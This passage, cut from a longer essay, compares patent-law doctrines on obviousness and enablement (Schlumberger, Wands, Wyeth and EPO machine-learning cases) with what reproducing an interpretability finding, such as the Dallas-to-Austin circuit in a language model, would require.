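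The 2010 case concerned a method of looking for oil under the sea. Companies used sound waves to find thin layers of rock that might hold oil, but they had to drill to learn whether a layer held oil or water. Each well cost about $25 million, and only about one in ten succeeded. Electromagnetic Geoservices patented a way of checking before drilling with an electromagnetic survey, which works because oil resists electric current much more than salt water does. Academics already knew how to do such surveys, but only two sets of suitable equipment existed, one at Cambridge and Southampton and the other in San Diego. The geophysicists who searched for oil knew little about the technique and saw no use for it.

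This put the patent owner in a difficult position. Nobody could carry out the invention without an expert in electromagnetic surveys, so the patent disclosed enough only if its skilled reader was a team that included one. But the owner's barrister conceded that if an oil geophysicist had described the problem to such an expert, the expert would have thought the idea worth trying. If the team included both of them from the start, the invention was on its face obvious. The trial judge held that it did include both, and that the patent was invalid.

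Lord Justice Jacob (2010), in *Schlumberger Holdings Limited v Electromagnetic Geoservices AS*, disagreed. His argument was roughly this:

1. A court considering disclosure imagines readers who have the patent in their hands. They know from it which skills they need.
2. A court considering obviousness imagines people who have never seen the patent and have only the problem.
3. Some inventions consist in bringing two fields together, so the relevant art is different before and after the invention.
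4. The team for obviousness should therefore have the skills that real research teams had at the time.

He compared the case with James Dyson's bagless vacuum cleaner. Real vacuum cleaner design teams had no cyclone experts because nobody had thought of bringing one in, and doing so was central to the invention. He also relied on a contrasting genetic engineering case, in which the discovery team had needed a protein chemist but people following the patent did not, because it gave them the chemist's results.

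The opposing barrister argued that "person skilled in the art" must mean the same thing in all three places where the European Patent Convention uses it. An earlier English judge had held that adding a new kind of expert to a team could never be inventive. Jacob answered that the phrase keeps its meaning but applies to different situations. As a safeguard, he kept the rule that an invention is unpatentable if it would have been obvious to either kind of expert alone.

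The court upheld the patents, the Kluwer Patent Blog reports. But 11 South Square's *Schlumberger Holdings v Electromagnetic Geoservices [2010] EWCA Civ 819* calls the ruling surprising because Jacob had said the opposite in an earlier case. He had reasoned there that if the skilled person will do an immense amount of work to carry out an invention, the same willingness must count when deciding what is obvious. The parties settled before the Supreme Court could hear an appeal. Two years later the Court of Appeal followed Jacob's emphasis on real research teams, according to NIPC Law's *Medimmune v Novartis* (2012).

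Jacob's later view is more convincing for inventions that join two fields, because a team that nobody would have assembled is a poor guide to what was obvious. However, his view weakens the double effect, since a patent owner can now sometimes have an expert reader for disclosure and a less expert one for obviousness. An interpretability journal could face the same choice. Suppose researchers find a circuit in a medical model and need a cardiologist to recognise what it computes. The journal could fairly expect the paper's readers to include a cardiologist, without assuming that interpretability teams would have thought to ask one.

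### Real practitioners and the fictional one

Jacob started from the teams that existed, but Eisenberg complains that US courts had stopped doing anything of the kind. The statutory test is what would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill. By 2004, she argues, the Federal Circuit considered that person's view only on what earlier documents meant, then decided for itself whether the invention was obvious. It also required written evidence. In *In re Lee* (2002), it set aside a rejection because the patent office had relied on "common knowledge and common sense" to explain why somebody would combine two documents.

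Practitioners know much that they never write down, such as which methods are worth trying and how to get them to work. This is especially true in industry, where people have few reasons to publish. If the law's skilled person knows only what is in the documents, that person is less capable than a real engineer, and trivial inventions get patented. Eisenberg distinguishes this error from hindsight, which may make an invention seem obvious to a judge looking back years later. A judge without the skill may instead fail to see that an invention is obvious. She thought the Federal Circuit had guarded carefully against hindsight but almost ignored judges' lack of skill.

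She also considers Rich's reasoning in *Standard Oil* circular, because he defines a patentable invention as one beyond the skilled person, and then defines the skilled person as someone who doesn't make patentable inventions. At worst, the standard could keep falling. If courts exclude everyone with a patent when they define ordinary skill, patents become easier to get, and courts then have to exclude still more people.

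Eisenberg proposed that the patent office consult working practitioners before it grants a patent, somewhat as journals consult reviewers. She suggested that less distinguished people might do this better than leading experts, because their skill is closer to ordinary. Competitors would have conflicts of interest, so she wanted the office to disclose reviewers' names and wait until applications were public. She accepted that reviewing every application would cost too much. In 2007 the Supreme Court's *KSR* decision credited the skilled person with ordinary creativity. Lemley and Durie, writing after that decision, still thought that courts were using a legal construct where they needed a realistic inquiry.

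The best defence of the skilled person is that it was meant as a legal standard, not a description of anyone real. Burk and Lemley call it a cousin of the reasonably prudent person, whose imaginary conduct courts use to judge negligence. A driver cannot escape liability just by showing that most people speed on that road. Similarly, the skilled person standard can reflect a judgment about what the public should get from a field without having to grant a patent in return. The standard is the same for every inventor, whether an ignorant genius or a Nobel laureate, and a judge can apply it without being an expert.

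This is a good reason to presume knowledge that no real person has, but a weaker reason to leave practitioners out. Eisenberg notes that the Supreme Court itself once compared obviousness to negligence, which courts treat as partly a question of fact. Jurors who decide whether a driver was careless have usually driven for years, but very few judges have developed ear drops. A court can therefore stipulate what the skilled person has read, but it needs evidence from practitioners about what someone of ordinary skill could do with that knowledge.

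Interpretability depends heavily on this kind of unwritten skill. In the Dallas work, people decided which features belonged together in the "Texas" group, and researchers probably learn to do that well through practice. If a journal judged such papers by an imaginary reader who had memorised the literature but never grouped features, it would ask authors to spell out steps that working researchers take for granted and would overrate results that those researchers consider routine.

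## Enablement: instructions a skilled reader can carry out

People who write technical accounts leave out steps they expect their colleagues to know. In patent law, a rule called enablement (sufficiency of disclosure in Europe) limits how much an inventor can leave out. A skilled person who reads the specification with the common knowledge of the field must be able to make and use the invention without undue experimentation. The specification must make this possible for everything the patent claims, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in its 2023 *Amgen* decision.

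Courts developed the "undue experimentation" test, and the phrase does not appear in the US statute. The Federal Circuit's *In re Wands* (1988) explains that the test depends on more than the amount of work. Readers may have to do much trial and error if it is routine, or if the specification gives them reasonable guidance on what to try. Inventors need not explain what is already well known. Two specifications could therefore require the same hours of work, and only one might pass because only its readers know what to do next when an attempt fails.

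### Testing each new ore

In 1906 Henry Livingstone Sulman and others obtained a US patent on a way of separating metal from crushed ore. Users stirred the ore with water and oil, drawing in air bubbles, and the metallic particles collected in a froth. But ores vary, so users had to run preliminary tests to find the best treatment for each one.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Minerals Separation, Ltd. v. Hyde* (1916) held that the need for such tests does not invalidate a patent if its description is definite enough to guide skilled people to a successful use. The law requires only as much precision as is reasonable for the subject. The Court upheld seven of the patent claims in dispute and struck down three. It also noted that the process had come into general use immediately and had largely replaced earlier ones. The Court treated this rapid adoption as evidence of a real invention, but the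 adoption also suggests that people in the industry could follow the instructions.

The Dallas experiment required a similar adjustment, because Lindsey and colleagues used stronger injections for places outside the United States than for California and Georgia. Someone trying another place would probably have to test several strengths. This seems closer to testing a new ore than to doing new research, because the experimenter knows what to vary and can see from the model's answer whether the injection worked.

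### Four antibodies out of nine, or out of 143

Jack Wands and two colleagues applied for a patent on a test for hepatitis B. The test uses antibodies, proteins that bind to a particular target, to detect a protein on the surface of the virus. Most such tests used a class of antibody called IgG. Researchers disliked another class, IgM, partly because it tends to clump, but the applicants found that it worked unexpectedly well. Their broadest claim covered the use of any IgM antibody that is monoclonal (made by a single line of identical cells) and binds to the viral protein tightly enough.

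To make such an antibody, a laboratory injects mice with the viral protein and removes their spleen cells, some of which produce antibodies. It fuses these cells with cancer cells so that the hybrids keep dividing, then screens the hybrids for the right antibody. The patent office conceded that all these methods were well known or adequately described. It objected only that a skilled person would have to do too much work to find a suitable antibody.

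The applicants gave the office all their results. Their first four attempts at fusing cells produced no hybrids. The next six produced 143 cell lines whose antibodies bound strongly to the viral protein in an initial test. The applicants analysed nine of these further and found that four met every condition of the patent claim. Of the other five, three produced IgG antibodies and two produced IgM antibodies whose exact binding strength had not been measured. The applicants froze the remaining 134 cell lines without further analysis.

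The patent office's appeal board divided 4 by 143 and got a success rate of 2.8%, which means a laboratory would have to analyse about 36 strongly binding antibodies, on average, to find one that met the patent claim. The applicants divided 4 by 9 and got 44%, which reduces that number to two or three.

The Federal Circuit sided with the applicants and called it "strained and unduly harsh" to count the frozen cell lines as failures. By the board's method, the more cell lines a laboratory saved without testing, the less reliable its procedure would appear. The court added that even a rate of 2.8% would not have established that the experimentation was undue, because a court cannot decide that question by a numerical cutoff.

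The court also disagreed with the board about what counts as one experiment. It thought that an experiment in this field is the whole attempt to make an antibody, from immunizing the mouse to the final screening. The applicants had completed that process three times, apparently once after they filed, and had found a suitable antibody each time. The court excused the four failed fusions because the applicants had not yet learned to fuse cells properly. That makes sense if the reader is a skilled person, because such a reader already knows how to fuse cells, and a beginner's failures are poor evidence that an expert could not follow the instructions.

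The court weighed eight factors, which it took from an earlier patent office decision, *In re Forman*. It did not rank them.

| Factor | Facts in the antibody case |
|---|---|
| Quantity of experimentation | Three complete attempts, all successful |
| Direction or guidance | Considerable, including a detailed procedure for immunising the mice |
| Working examples | The specification contained some |
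| Nature of the invention | Practitioners expect to screen many unsuitable cell lines |
| State of the prior art | The necessary methods were well known |
| Skill of people in the field | High |
| Predictability of the field | The board thought the results showed unreliability, and the court disagreed |
| Breadth of the patent claims | Any monoclonal IgM antibody that binds tightly enough |

The court was right to reject 2.8%, but 44% isn't much better. The applicants chose which nine antibodies to analyse, and nobody showed that they had chosen at random. Even if they had, four successes in nine would be compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 79%. Judge Pauline Newman, who dissented in part, thought four good antibodies were too few to support a patent claim to the whole class. Neither side offered evidence of how many cell lines a practitioner would consider too many to screen, which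 might have helped the court more than either percentage.

Interpretability results can have the same ambiguity. If researchers report that four circuits passed an intervention test, readers also need to know how many circuits they tested, how many others they found but set aside, and how they chose between them.

### A dose left to the doctor

Wyeth owned two patents on treating lung cancers that resist the drugs gefitinib and erlotinib. Those drugs bind reversibly to a receptor that helps cancer cells grow. Wyeth's patents covered daily treatment with a "unit dosage" of any drug that binds irreversibly at a particular place on the receptor. A jury found that AstraZeneca had induced infringement through its drug Tagrisso and awarded Wyeth $107.5 million. The trial judge set the verdict aside for lack of enablement, and the Federal Circuit agreed in *Wyeth LLC v. AstraZeneca Pharmaceuticals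 LP* on 9 July 2026.

The specification defined a unit dosage as an amount calculated to produce the desired therapeutic effect. Wyeth had written that the "skilled artisan is aware of the effective dose for each patient". It projected a total daily dose of about 1 to 1,000 mg, preferably 2 to 500 mg, but also gave a general range of about 0.5 to 1,000 mg per kilogram of body weight. For a 70 kg patient, the upper end of that range would be 70 grams a day, 70 times the projected maximum.

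The specification described test-tube experiments with three drugs but gave no example of a working dose for a patient and no way to calculate one from the test-tube results. At trial, AstraZeneca presented evidence that, for two of the three drugs, any dose in the ranges that was high enough to work would be more than patients could tolerate. Wyeth did not rebut this, and some of its own witnesses agreed with important parts of it. One of the inventors accepted that the drug concentrations in the patents were five times higher than doctors could achieve in patients.

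Wyeth argued that its patent claims required only a dose that inhibits the receptor and kills cancer cells, and that drug safety was a matter for the regulator. It also argued that finding a dose was conventional work, because skilled people knew of earlier studies of similar drugs. Its lawyer told the judges that there was nothing novel about the dosage range.

The court agreed that the patents did not have to meet the regulator's standards for safety or effectiveness. But the patents claimed giving a drug to a patient every day, so killing cells in a test tube was not enough. Inventors may leave out what is well known, but the court, quoting a 1997 decision, called this allowance "merely a rule of supplementation, not a substitute for a basic enabling disclosure". Common knowledge can fill gaps, but the inventor has to supply the instructions for whatever is new.

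This rule is hard to apply when the two sides disagree about what is new. If dose-finding was conventional, Wyeth was only asking its readers to supply what they already knew. The court replied that, according to Wyeth's own specification, the right dose depended on the drug, the patient, the severity of the disease and how the drug was given, so finding it was not routine. That reply is fairly weak on its own, because doctors routinely adjust doses to suit their patients. The evidence on toxicity is much stronger, because someone who relied on Wyeth's ranges could easily have chosen an intolerable dose and had no instructions for finding a better one. The hepatitis researchers also relied on well-known methods, but those methods produced a suitable antibody whenever the researchers completed the process.

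The Federal Circuit recognised that inventors may normally claim a treatment with a range of doses, without clinical data, and leave the regulator to check that it is safe and effective. It objected to a combination of problems in these patents: the claims were limited to doses for patients, the only guidance was a broad range that included toxic doses, and the patents gave no actual dose for any drug the claims covered.

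By analogy, an interpretability paper could leave readers to find the relevant features themselves if a standard method reliably finds them and the paper's contribution is an account of what they do. If the contribution is finding the features, the authors should explain how they found them. It would not be enough to write that a skilled researcher will know which features to use.

### Machine-learning patents in Europe

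Article 83 of the European Patent Convention requires an application to disclose an invention clearly and completely enough for a skilled person to carry it out. Appeal boards at the European Patent Office (EPO) ask whether the skilled person could do so without undue burden. They have applied this test to several inventions that use machine learning.

One patent application described a way to measure how much blood the heart pumps without putting an instrument inside the body. A device measured the blood pressure curve at an outlying part of the body, such as an arm, and a neural network converted it into the equivalent curve for the aorta, the main artery. The applicant wrote only that the training data should cover patients of different ages, sexes, body types and states of health. The EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 0161/18* (2020) found that a skilled person could not reproduce the training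 from this, because the application neither explained which input data were suitable nor included a suitable data set.

The same gap counted against the applicant on inventive step, the European counterpart of non-obviousness. The applicant argued that its network made the measurement more precise, but the board refused to credit this without details of the training. The board also pointed to a 2001 paper that had already used a neural network for the same conversion. This is in slight tension with the first finding, since a skilled person who knew that paper might have learned from it how to train such a network. A possible answer is that a single conference paper is not common knowledge. The applicant did not respond to the board's objections and asked for a decision on the file, so no one argued against the board's reasoning.

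The owner of a steelmaking patent defended it more vigorously. Vessels that hold molten metal have a heat-resistant lining that wears away, and the patent covered a method of calculating the wear. Users would collect data on the lining, the molten metal and the production process, build a computational model from them, and adjust it to measurements of the lining's thickness. But many of the inputs were broad categories, such as "material properties" and "metallurgical parameters". The patent mentioned a neural network but did not specify its structure or how to train it.

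The owner argued that nobody needed to know how each input affected the wear, because machine learning models learn such relationships in training and give little weight to irrelevant inputs. In its view, only someone who wanted to understand the causes of wear would need a research programme. The owner also proposed using data from a steelworks' normal operations.

The EPO Board of Appeal rejected these arguments in *T 1669/21* (2024). It accepted that a skilled person could choose a plausible set of inputs, but found no evidence that any particular set would work. Training may filter out an irrelevant input but cannot make up for a missing important one. Steelworks also try to keep their processes as constant as possible, so data from normal operation might vary too little for the model to learn much, and it could learn chance correlations instead. Each trial would require measurements,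 a new model and a check of its predictions. Trying out the possible combinations of inputs would amount to an extensive research programme, and it did not matter that working out the causes would take even more effort.

The board considered the patent little more than the idea of connecting inputs to outputs through a "black box" and the assumption that this would work. It wanted at least one reproducible example, with specific inputs, a specific output, a model and a training method, and some reason to believe the example worked. It did not object to the owner's ignorance of the causes as such.

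A third case shows that producing an example later does not fix the problem. The Japanese company Ebara had a patent on a device that estimates the composition of rubbish in a waste pit from photographs, to help an incinerator plant handle it better. The claim covered any "data of" an image as input and any "value representing composition" as output. The output could be a rough label, such as high, medium or low calorific value, or a flammability score in steps of 1%. The patent listed well-known types of machine learning but gave no details of a working system.

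During the appeal in *T 0048/24* (EPO Boards of Appeal, 2025), Ebara submitted a detailed example, with photographs, statistics on the training data, the learning method and the accuracy of the results. The board accepted that this showed one way the invention could work. But it revoked the patent because the details were neither in the patent nor part of common knowledge, and because an example with three rough labels did not show how to get a score accurate to 1%.

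The board found the burden undue because readers had no guidance on which data and models were promising and would have had to try the alternatives one by one, not only because the patent claim was broad or each trial took some effort. This reasoning is close to the American distinction between routine screening and unguided research. The hepatitis researchers' readers might also have had to test many candidates, but they knew how to make them and how to recognise a good one.

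### Whether opaque models strain the rule

Writers on patent law disagree about whether neural networks need a different rule. Rudzite (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and the Sufficient-Disclosure Requirement under the European Patent Convention*, argues that inventors may struggle to satisfy Article 83 when they cannot explain how a system turns inputs into outputs. Lawmakers designed the requirement before such systems existed, and inventors who cannot meet it may keep their work secret. Some scholars propose that inventors deposit their algorithms, as they already deposit microorganisms that they cannot describe adequately in words. Rudzite prefers certification, which could ease the burden of disclosure without requiring inventors to hand over their algorithms or training data.

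Ferrero Guillén and Breckwoldt Jurado (2023), in *Vagueness in Artificial Intelligence*, also worry that opaque decision-making makes inventions harder to reproduce. They compared a patent on a core AI technique with one on an application of AI and found that the two disclosed their inventions differently. They recommend that inventors report performance metrics and benchmarks, that patent offices introduce a standard chart for patent claims, and that outside experts review applications. These proposals seem sensible, although two patents cannot show how common the problem is.

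The board in the rubbish case saw no reason to treat machine learning differently from other fields. The patent attorneys Ortlieb, Kampmann and Maidl take the same view in *Shedding light on the black box*, a sponsored article. They write that AI has brought no new rules, only "new, and particularly spectacular, ways of breaking the old ones". They suggest asking what a skilled person would do anyway, and requiring guidance from the inventor only where that would lead to failure. They base this on six appeal decisions, which don't all support it equally well. One of them, the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 1425/21* (2024), concerns a Google application about training small models to imitate larger ones, and its official keywords list lack of inventive step, not insufficient disclosure.

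The three cases on blood pressure, furnaces and rubbish better fit the view that the existing rule is adequate. The applicants could have specified their inputs, training data and type of model without understanding what went on inside the network. Ebara in effect proved this when it produced its example. Even on Rudzite's account, the Convention generally requires a technical description that lets others reproduce the invention, not a justification of each output. Reproduction means that the invention works about as often as one would statistically expect, so a second laboratory could succeed with a network whose weights were quite different from the first one's.

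Opacity is a bigger problem for inventors who claim much more than they have tried. The owner of the furnace patent wanted to cover many combinations of inputs. An inventor who doesn't know why one combination works has little basis for telling readers which others will.

### The form of a standard for interpretability

An equivalent standard for interpretability would name a reader and a task, limit the effort that the reader may have to spend, and require enough content for the reader to succeed. None of these patent decisions proposes such a standard. For the Dallas finding, it might look like this, with figures chosen only for illustration:

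- Reader: a researcher with a year's experience of transcoders and interventions, who has the model's weights and the trained transcoder.
- Task: replace the Texas features with features for another US state, and make that state's capital the model's top answer.
- Allowed effort: one week of routine work, including tests of several injection strengths.
- Required content: the prompts, the features in each group, where and how the authors intervened, a worked example with its strength and result, and the number of swaps they tried.

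The task a reader must be able to carry out should match what the researchers claim. Wyeth wanted the court to ask whether readers could kill cancer cells, but its patent claims covered treating patients, which is much harder. If interpretability researchers claim only that a mechanism exists on one prompt, a reader should be able to repeat the experiment on that prompt. If they claim that the model generally answers such questions in two steps, the reader should be able to find those steps on new prompts, which takes more guidance.

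A one-week limit would be easy for a journal to apply, but it could be unfair to work that is slow but straightforward. The hepatitis applicants similarly argued that the law should not be harsher on a field because its routine experiments take a long time. A better rule might limit both time and computing, and require that the reader not have to invent a new method. Journals could ask working researchers what they consider routine, the kind of evidence nobody gave the court about screening antibodies.

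The required content also shouldn't become a fixed checklist. The EPO Boards of Appeal pointed out in the rubbish case that a skilled person may be able to work out what kind of model to use from clearly defined inputs and outputs, or what a model is suitable for from a clear definition of the model. Similarly, if the reader only has to repeat the swap, authors who publish the exact features they used may not need to describe every step of their search for them. They would need to describe the search if the reader has to find the corresponding features in another model.

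## Reproducing an interpretability finding from its published account

Reproducing the Dallas finding could mean three things. A researcher could repeat the procedure, tracing the prompt, grouping the features and intervening on them, whatever the outcome. She could try to get the same result on the same model, so that exchanging Texas for California again makes Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento". Or she could look for the same two steps in another model. People call all three replication, but they need different materials and support different conclusions. Finding the two steps in ten other models, for example, would make the account of Haiku more plausible without testing Haiku itself.

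### What a second team needs

To repeat the whole experiment on Haiku, an outside team would need everything in the left-hand column.

| Needed | Purpose | Available for the Dallas finding? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | To read and change internal activity | No, Anthropic keeps them private |
| The prompts | To produce the behaviour | Yes |
| The trained transcoder | To supply the features | No |
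| A recipe and data for training a transcoder | To make another one | Much of the recipe, but not the data |
| Code | To build graphs and intervene | Partly at first; a library for open models came later |
| Pruning thresholds | To decide which features stay in the graph | Yes |
| Intervention settings | To fix the features, strengths and layers | Largely |
| Rules for naming and grouping features | To reduce hundreds of features to a few steps | Only general guidance and examples |

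Ameisen and colleagues keep the features responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the connections responsible for about 98% of what remains. They call these values arbitrary because they picked them by hand to keep the graphs readable. A second team can easily copy the thresholds, but it would learn more by trying others too.

Grouping is much harder to copy. Ameisen and colleagues group features that respond to similar texts, or that have similar effects or connections, depending on the claim they want to make. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Two competent teams could therefore draw different diagrams from the same graph. Lindsey and colleagues did settle their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not keep adjusting the "Texas" group until the experiment worked.

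"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. Someone who picks a new prompt and gets an unreadable graph may have done nothing wrong, so this failure is weak evidence against the original finding.

### The Dallas mechanism in other models

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a library for tracing models whose weights are public, and an interactive interface on the website Neuronpedia. The non-profit EleutherAI wrote a separate library, and the company Goodfire built its own version. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations then reviewed the results in a joint article. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" activated Texas features and then features that promote "Austin". The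 graph also had shortcuts from Dallas to Austin, as it did for Anthropic's Haiku model.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) wrote 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country, and traced each one in Gemma-2-2B with the released tools. A language model, GPT-5 mini, described the features and sorted them into groups. It produced a group for the intermediate step on 97 prompts. The researchers checked the other three by hand and found that GPT-5 mini had overlooked the relevant features in two, and that the pruned graph for the third contained none.

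GPT-5 mini's input included each prompt and Gemma's three most likely answers, and it could presumably link Dallas to Texas. It could therefore have labelled an ambiguous group "Texas" because the prompt suggested that label. But Patel and colleagues also intervened on the groups. Switching a group off generally made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activity generally made it more likely, including on prompts that Gemma had answered wrongly. These effects would be unlikely if the labels were merely plausible.

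Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gives similar results without a transcoder. *ADAG* (2026) groups the model's own neurons and reports the effect of steering each group. Steering the group labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" with a probability of 53% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22%. Steering a group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93%. One would expect this if the model had completed the step from Dallas to Texas but could no longer complete the step from Texas to its capital.

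These studies are good evidence that language models often answer such questions in two steps. They use different models, training and, partly, methods, so a fault in one transcoder could not explain all their results. They are still indirect evidence about Haiku, and no outside team appears to have repeated the California swap on it.

### Three readers of the Dallas paper

The eight factors from *In re Wands* are one way to assess how much work such a reproduction would take. No court or interpretability researcher has applied them to a finding of this kind, so the judgments below are estimates made by analogy.

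Suppose three researchers each have a year's experience with transcoders and a week for the task. The first works at Anthropic and has Haiku's weights and transcoder. The second works elsewhere and has Gemma-2-2B, a ready-made transcoder and the released tools. The third has only the Dallas paper and its companion on methods. Each tries to make a model name another state's capital by swapping in that state's features.

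Four of the factors are the same for every reader. Readers' skill is equal by assumption. Given the nature of the work, practitioners expect many unreadable graphs. By March 2025 the prior art already included transcoders and interventions. The claim is narrow, since Lindsey and colleagues say only that the mechanism exists on this prompt. The other four factors depend on the reader.

| Factor | Colleague at Anthropic | Outsider with open model and tools | Outsider with only the papers |
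|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of experimentation | Probably hours | Probably a few days | Probably weeks, including writing code and training a transcoder |
| Guidance | The papers and the people who wrote them | The papers, documentation and shared graphs | The papers |
| Working examples | The original experiment | Traced graphs of similar prompts in the same model | Five swaps in a model the reader cannot open |
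| Predictability | High | Fairly high, given 97 prompts out of 100 | Uncertain until the new transcoder is ready |

The colleague should succeed easily. The outsider with tools should also succeed, but only in showing that Gemma has such a mechanism. The outsider with only the papers would have to build much of the tooling first. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder takes about 210 hours on one H100, a specialised AI chip, for Gemma-2-2B, and about 3,844 hours for a larger one for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open library for this task, reports training one for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours on eight such chips. This is too much work for a one-week test that includes writing the software, but it may not be undue experimentation. The papers describe what to build and how to test it, so the work is long but guided,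 as it was in making the hepatitis antibodies.

None of this helps either outsider with Haiku, because skill and patience can't get them the model's weights. The *Wands* factors don't account for this. They measure how much work a reader must do, assuming the reader can get the materials.

A patent must also enable its reader at the filing date, which is why Ebara's later example could not save its patent on sorting rubbish. Under that rule, a library released in May could not fill a gap in a paper published in March. The rule makes sense for patents because an owner could otherwise claim a whole field first and work out the details later. Researchers get no exclusive right from a paper, so a journal could reasonably let them add tools after publication, provided it judged the paper reproducible only from the date they were added.

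### What happens when somebody runs the code

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, had AI agents re-run 30 pieces of interpretability research, ten written by people and twenty produced by AI research agents, and check them against a list. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure.

The standard behind that figure is stricter than it sounds, because each check ran three times and a failure in any run counted. Many failures came from missing software packages or arrays of the wrong shape, which a skilled reader routinely fixes. Others were more serious. In a study of how a model predicts acronyms, the agents found a circuit that overlapped with the original one, but they got a score of 0.72 where the original report gave 0.66. The original run had evaluated only some of the examples. The new score was better, but a reader of the report could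 not have known how the original score arose.

Bai and colleagues also tested one evaluator that could read the report but not the code, and another that could read the code but not run it. The full system agreed with human experts on more than 80% of judgments, while these two averaged only about 45% agreement with the experts. The exact percentages are uncertain because the experts were three of the authors, and only one of them judged each piece of research. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a written account alone is not enough to judge reproducibility well.

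*Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system given a harder task. It received only the claims from 16 recent interpretability papers, without the papers or their code, and had to design and run its own test of each. Judges gave it 92.2% for carrying out experiments and 86.5% for analysing results, ahead of two other AI systems. Those scores rate the quality of the work, not how many of the 16 claims its tests supported. They do suggest that a clear claim and an open model may sometimes be enough for a capable replicator, though whether an AI system should count as the skilled reader is a separate question.

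### What a laser builder could not learn from the page

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed British groups trying to build a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Descriptions of the laser were in print, but Collins found no group that had built a working one from written sources alone. The successful groups had all been in contact with people who had already made one work, and talking to someone who merely knew about the laser was not enough.

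Collins explained this by tacit knowledge, which people can use and pass on by working together but do not, or cannot, write down. Sometimes they don't know they have it. For example, one of the laser's electrical leads had to be short, but circuit diagrams don't show how long a lead is. A builder could therefore copy the diagram perfectly and get a laser that never worked. One builder got the length right by imitating a machine he had seen.

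Interpretability researchers have an advantage over laser builders because they can copy software exactly. Released code contains every setting, whether or not its author realised that the setting mattered. But it leaves out the researcher's judgment. Lindsey and colleagues report that an experienced researcher can sometimes spot the main mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes, but they cannot publish that experience. The EleutherAI and Goodfire researchers who rebuilt their method wrote the joint article with Anthropic's researchers, so their success does not show what a stranger could do with the papers alone.

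Some of this judgment may be easier to automate than Collins's example suggests. Patel and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini's groups of features with human ones on 15 graphs. Another language model read a description of each group and tried to pick out a member from ten candidate features. It succeeded 67% of the time with the human groups and 81% with GPT-5 mini's groups of the 50 most influential features. But this test measures how coherent a group is, not whether it is the right group for explaining the behaviour. On arithmetic prompts, GPT-5 mini's labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about.

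### Different explanations that pass the same tests

Suppose a second team repeats an experiment and every number matches. The explanation could still be only one of many that would have passed.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in a network small enough to search almost completely. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched in two ways:

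- They looked for circuits that still gave every correct answer after they had removed the rest of the network. Then they looked for ways to read each remaining neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its activity.
- They started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. A match passed if every intervention on the neurons had the same effect as the corresponding change in the algorithm.

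The circuit search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 explanations in all. The other search covered only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another, because they described different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. None of their networks had exactly one explanation. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

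These counts probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree, since two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. It is also unclear how far the result extends to language models, which are much larger but also do much more. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but reply that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should explain why. That seems fair, especially as researchers already have two explanations of how language models add. Some researchers found evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task instead contain features that act as lookup tables. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suspect that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures into separate features.

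The Dallas claim is fairly safe from this objection because it is modest. Many incompatible accounts of the full circuit could all include activity in Haiku that stands for Texas and helps produce "Austin". A claim to have found *the* algorithm would be much more vulnerable. Méloux and colleagues add that someone with a pragmatic view of explanation may not need a unique explanation, as long as the one they have predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it.

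A repeated experiment also relies on the assumptions of the original. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state the assumptions that connect an intervention to a causal conclusion. A swap that changes the answer shows that the altered activity *can* affect the answer. Concluding that the model normally works this way requires further assumptions, for example that the swap did not activate a parallel route that is usually inactive. If that assumption is false, a second team will not discover the error by making the same swap.

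Lin and Liu checked how often papers state such assumptions. In ten well-known papers, a single coder found no section devoted to them, although six papers discussed them in part. Two coders then examined 30 papers and again found no such section. They judged that 19 to 26 of the 30, depending on how disagreements were settled, used a score such as faithfulness as evidence for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true.

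The larger audit is the weaker one. Its coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. They could rarely tell from an abstract whether a paper had a section on assumptions, so a count of zero was almost guaranteed. They also agreed poorly on how far each paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The audit of ten papers covered the main texts, but its sample was hand-picked. Lin and Liu say that their case does not depend on how common the problem is. Authors could follow their proposal with little effort by saying whether the claim is causal, listing the assumptions, testing at least one, and explaining what would change if it failed.

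### Retrained tools find different features

A reader who cannot get the original transcoder might train another one from the published recipe, but evidence on sparse autoencoders suggests that the new one would contain different features.

Training starts from random numbers, and a number called the seed determines which ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the seed. They paired each feature in one with a feature in the other so as to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. An autoencoder has one set of weights that detects a feature and another that writes it back, and they did the pairing separately for each. They called a feature shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity measures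 how closely two directions align, and is 1 when they are identical.)

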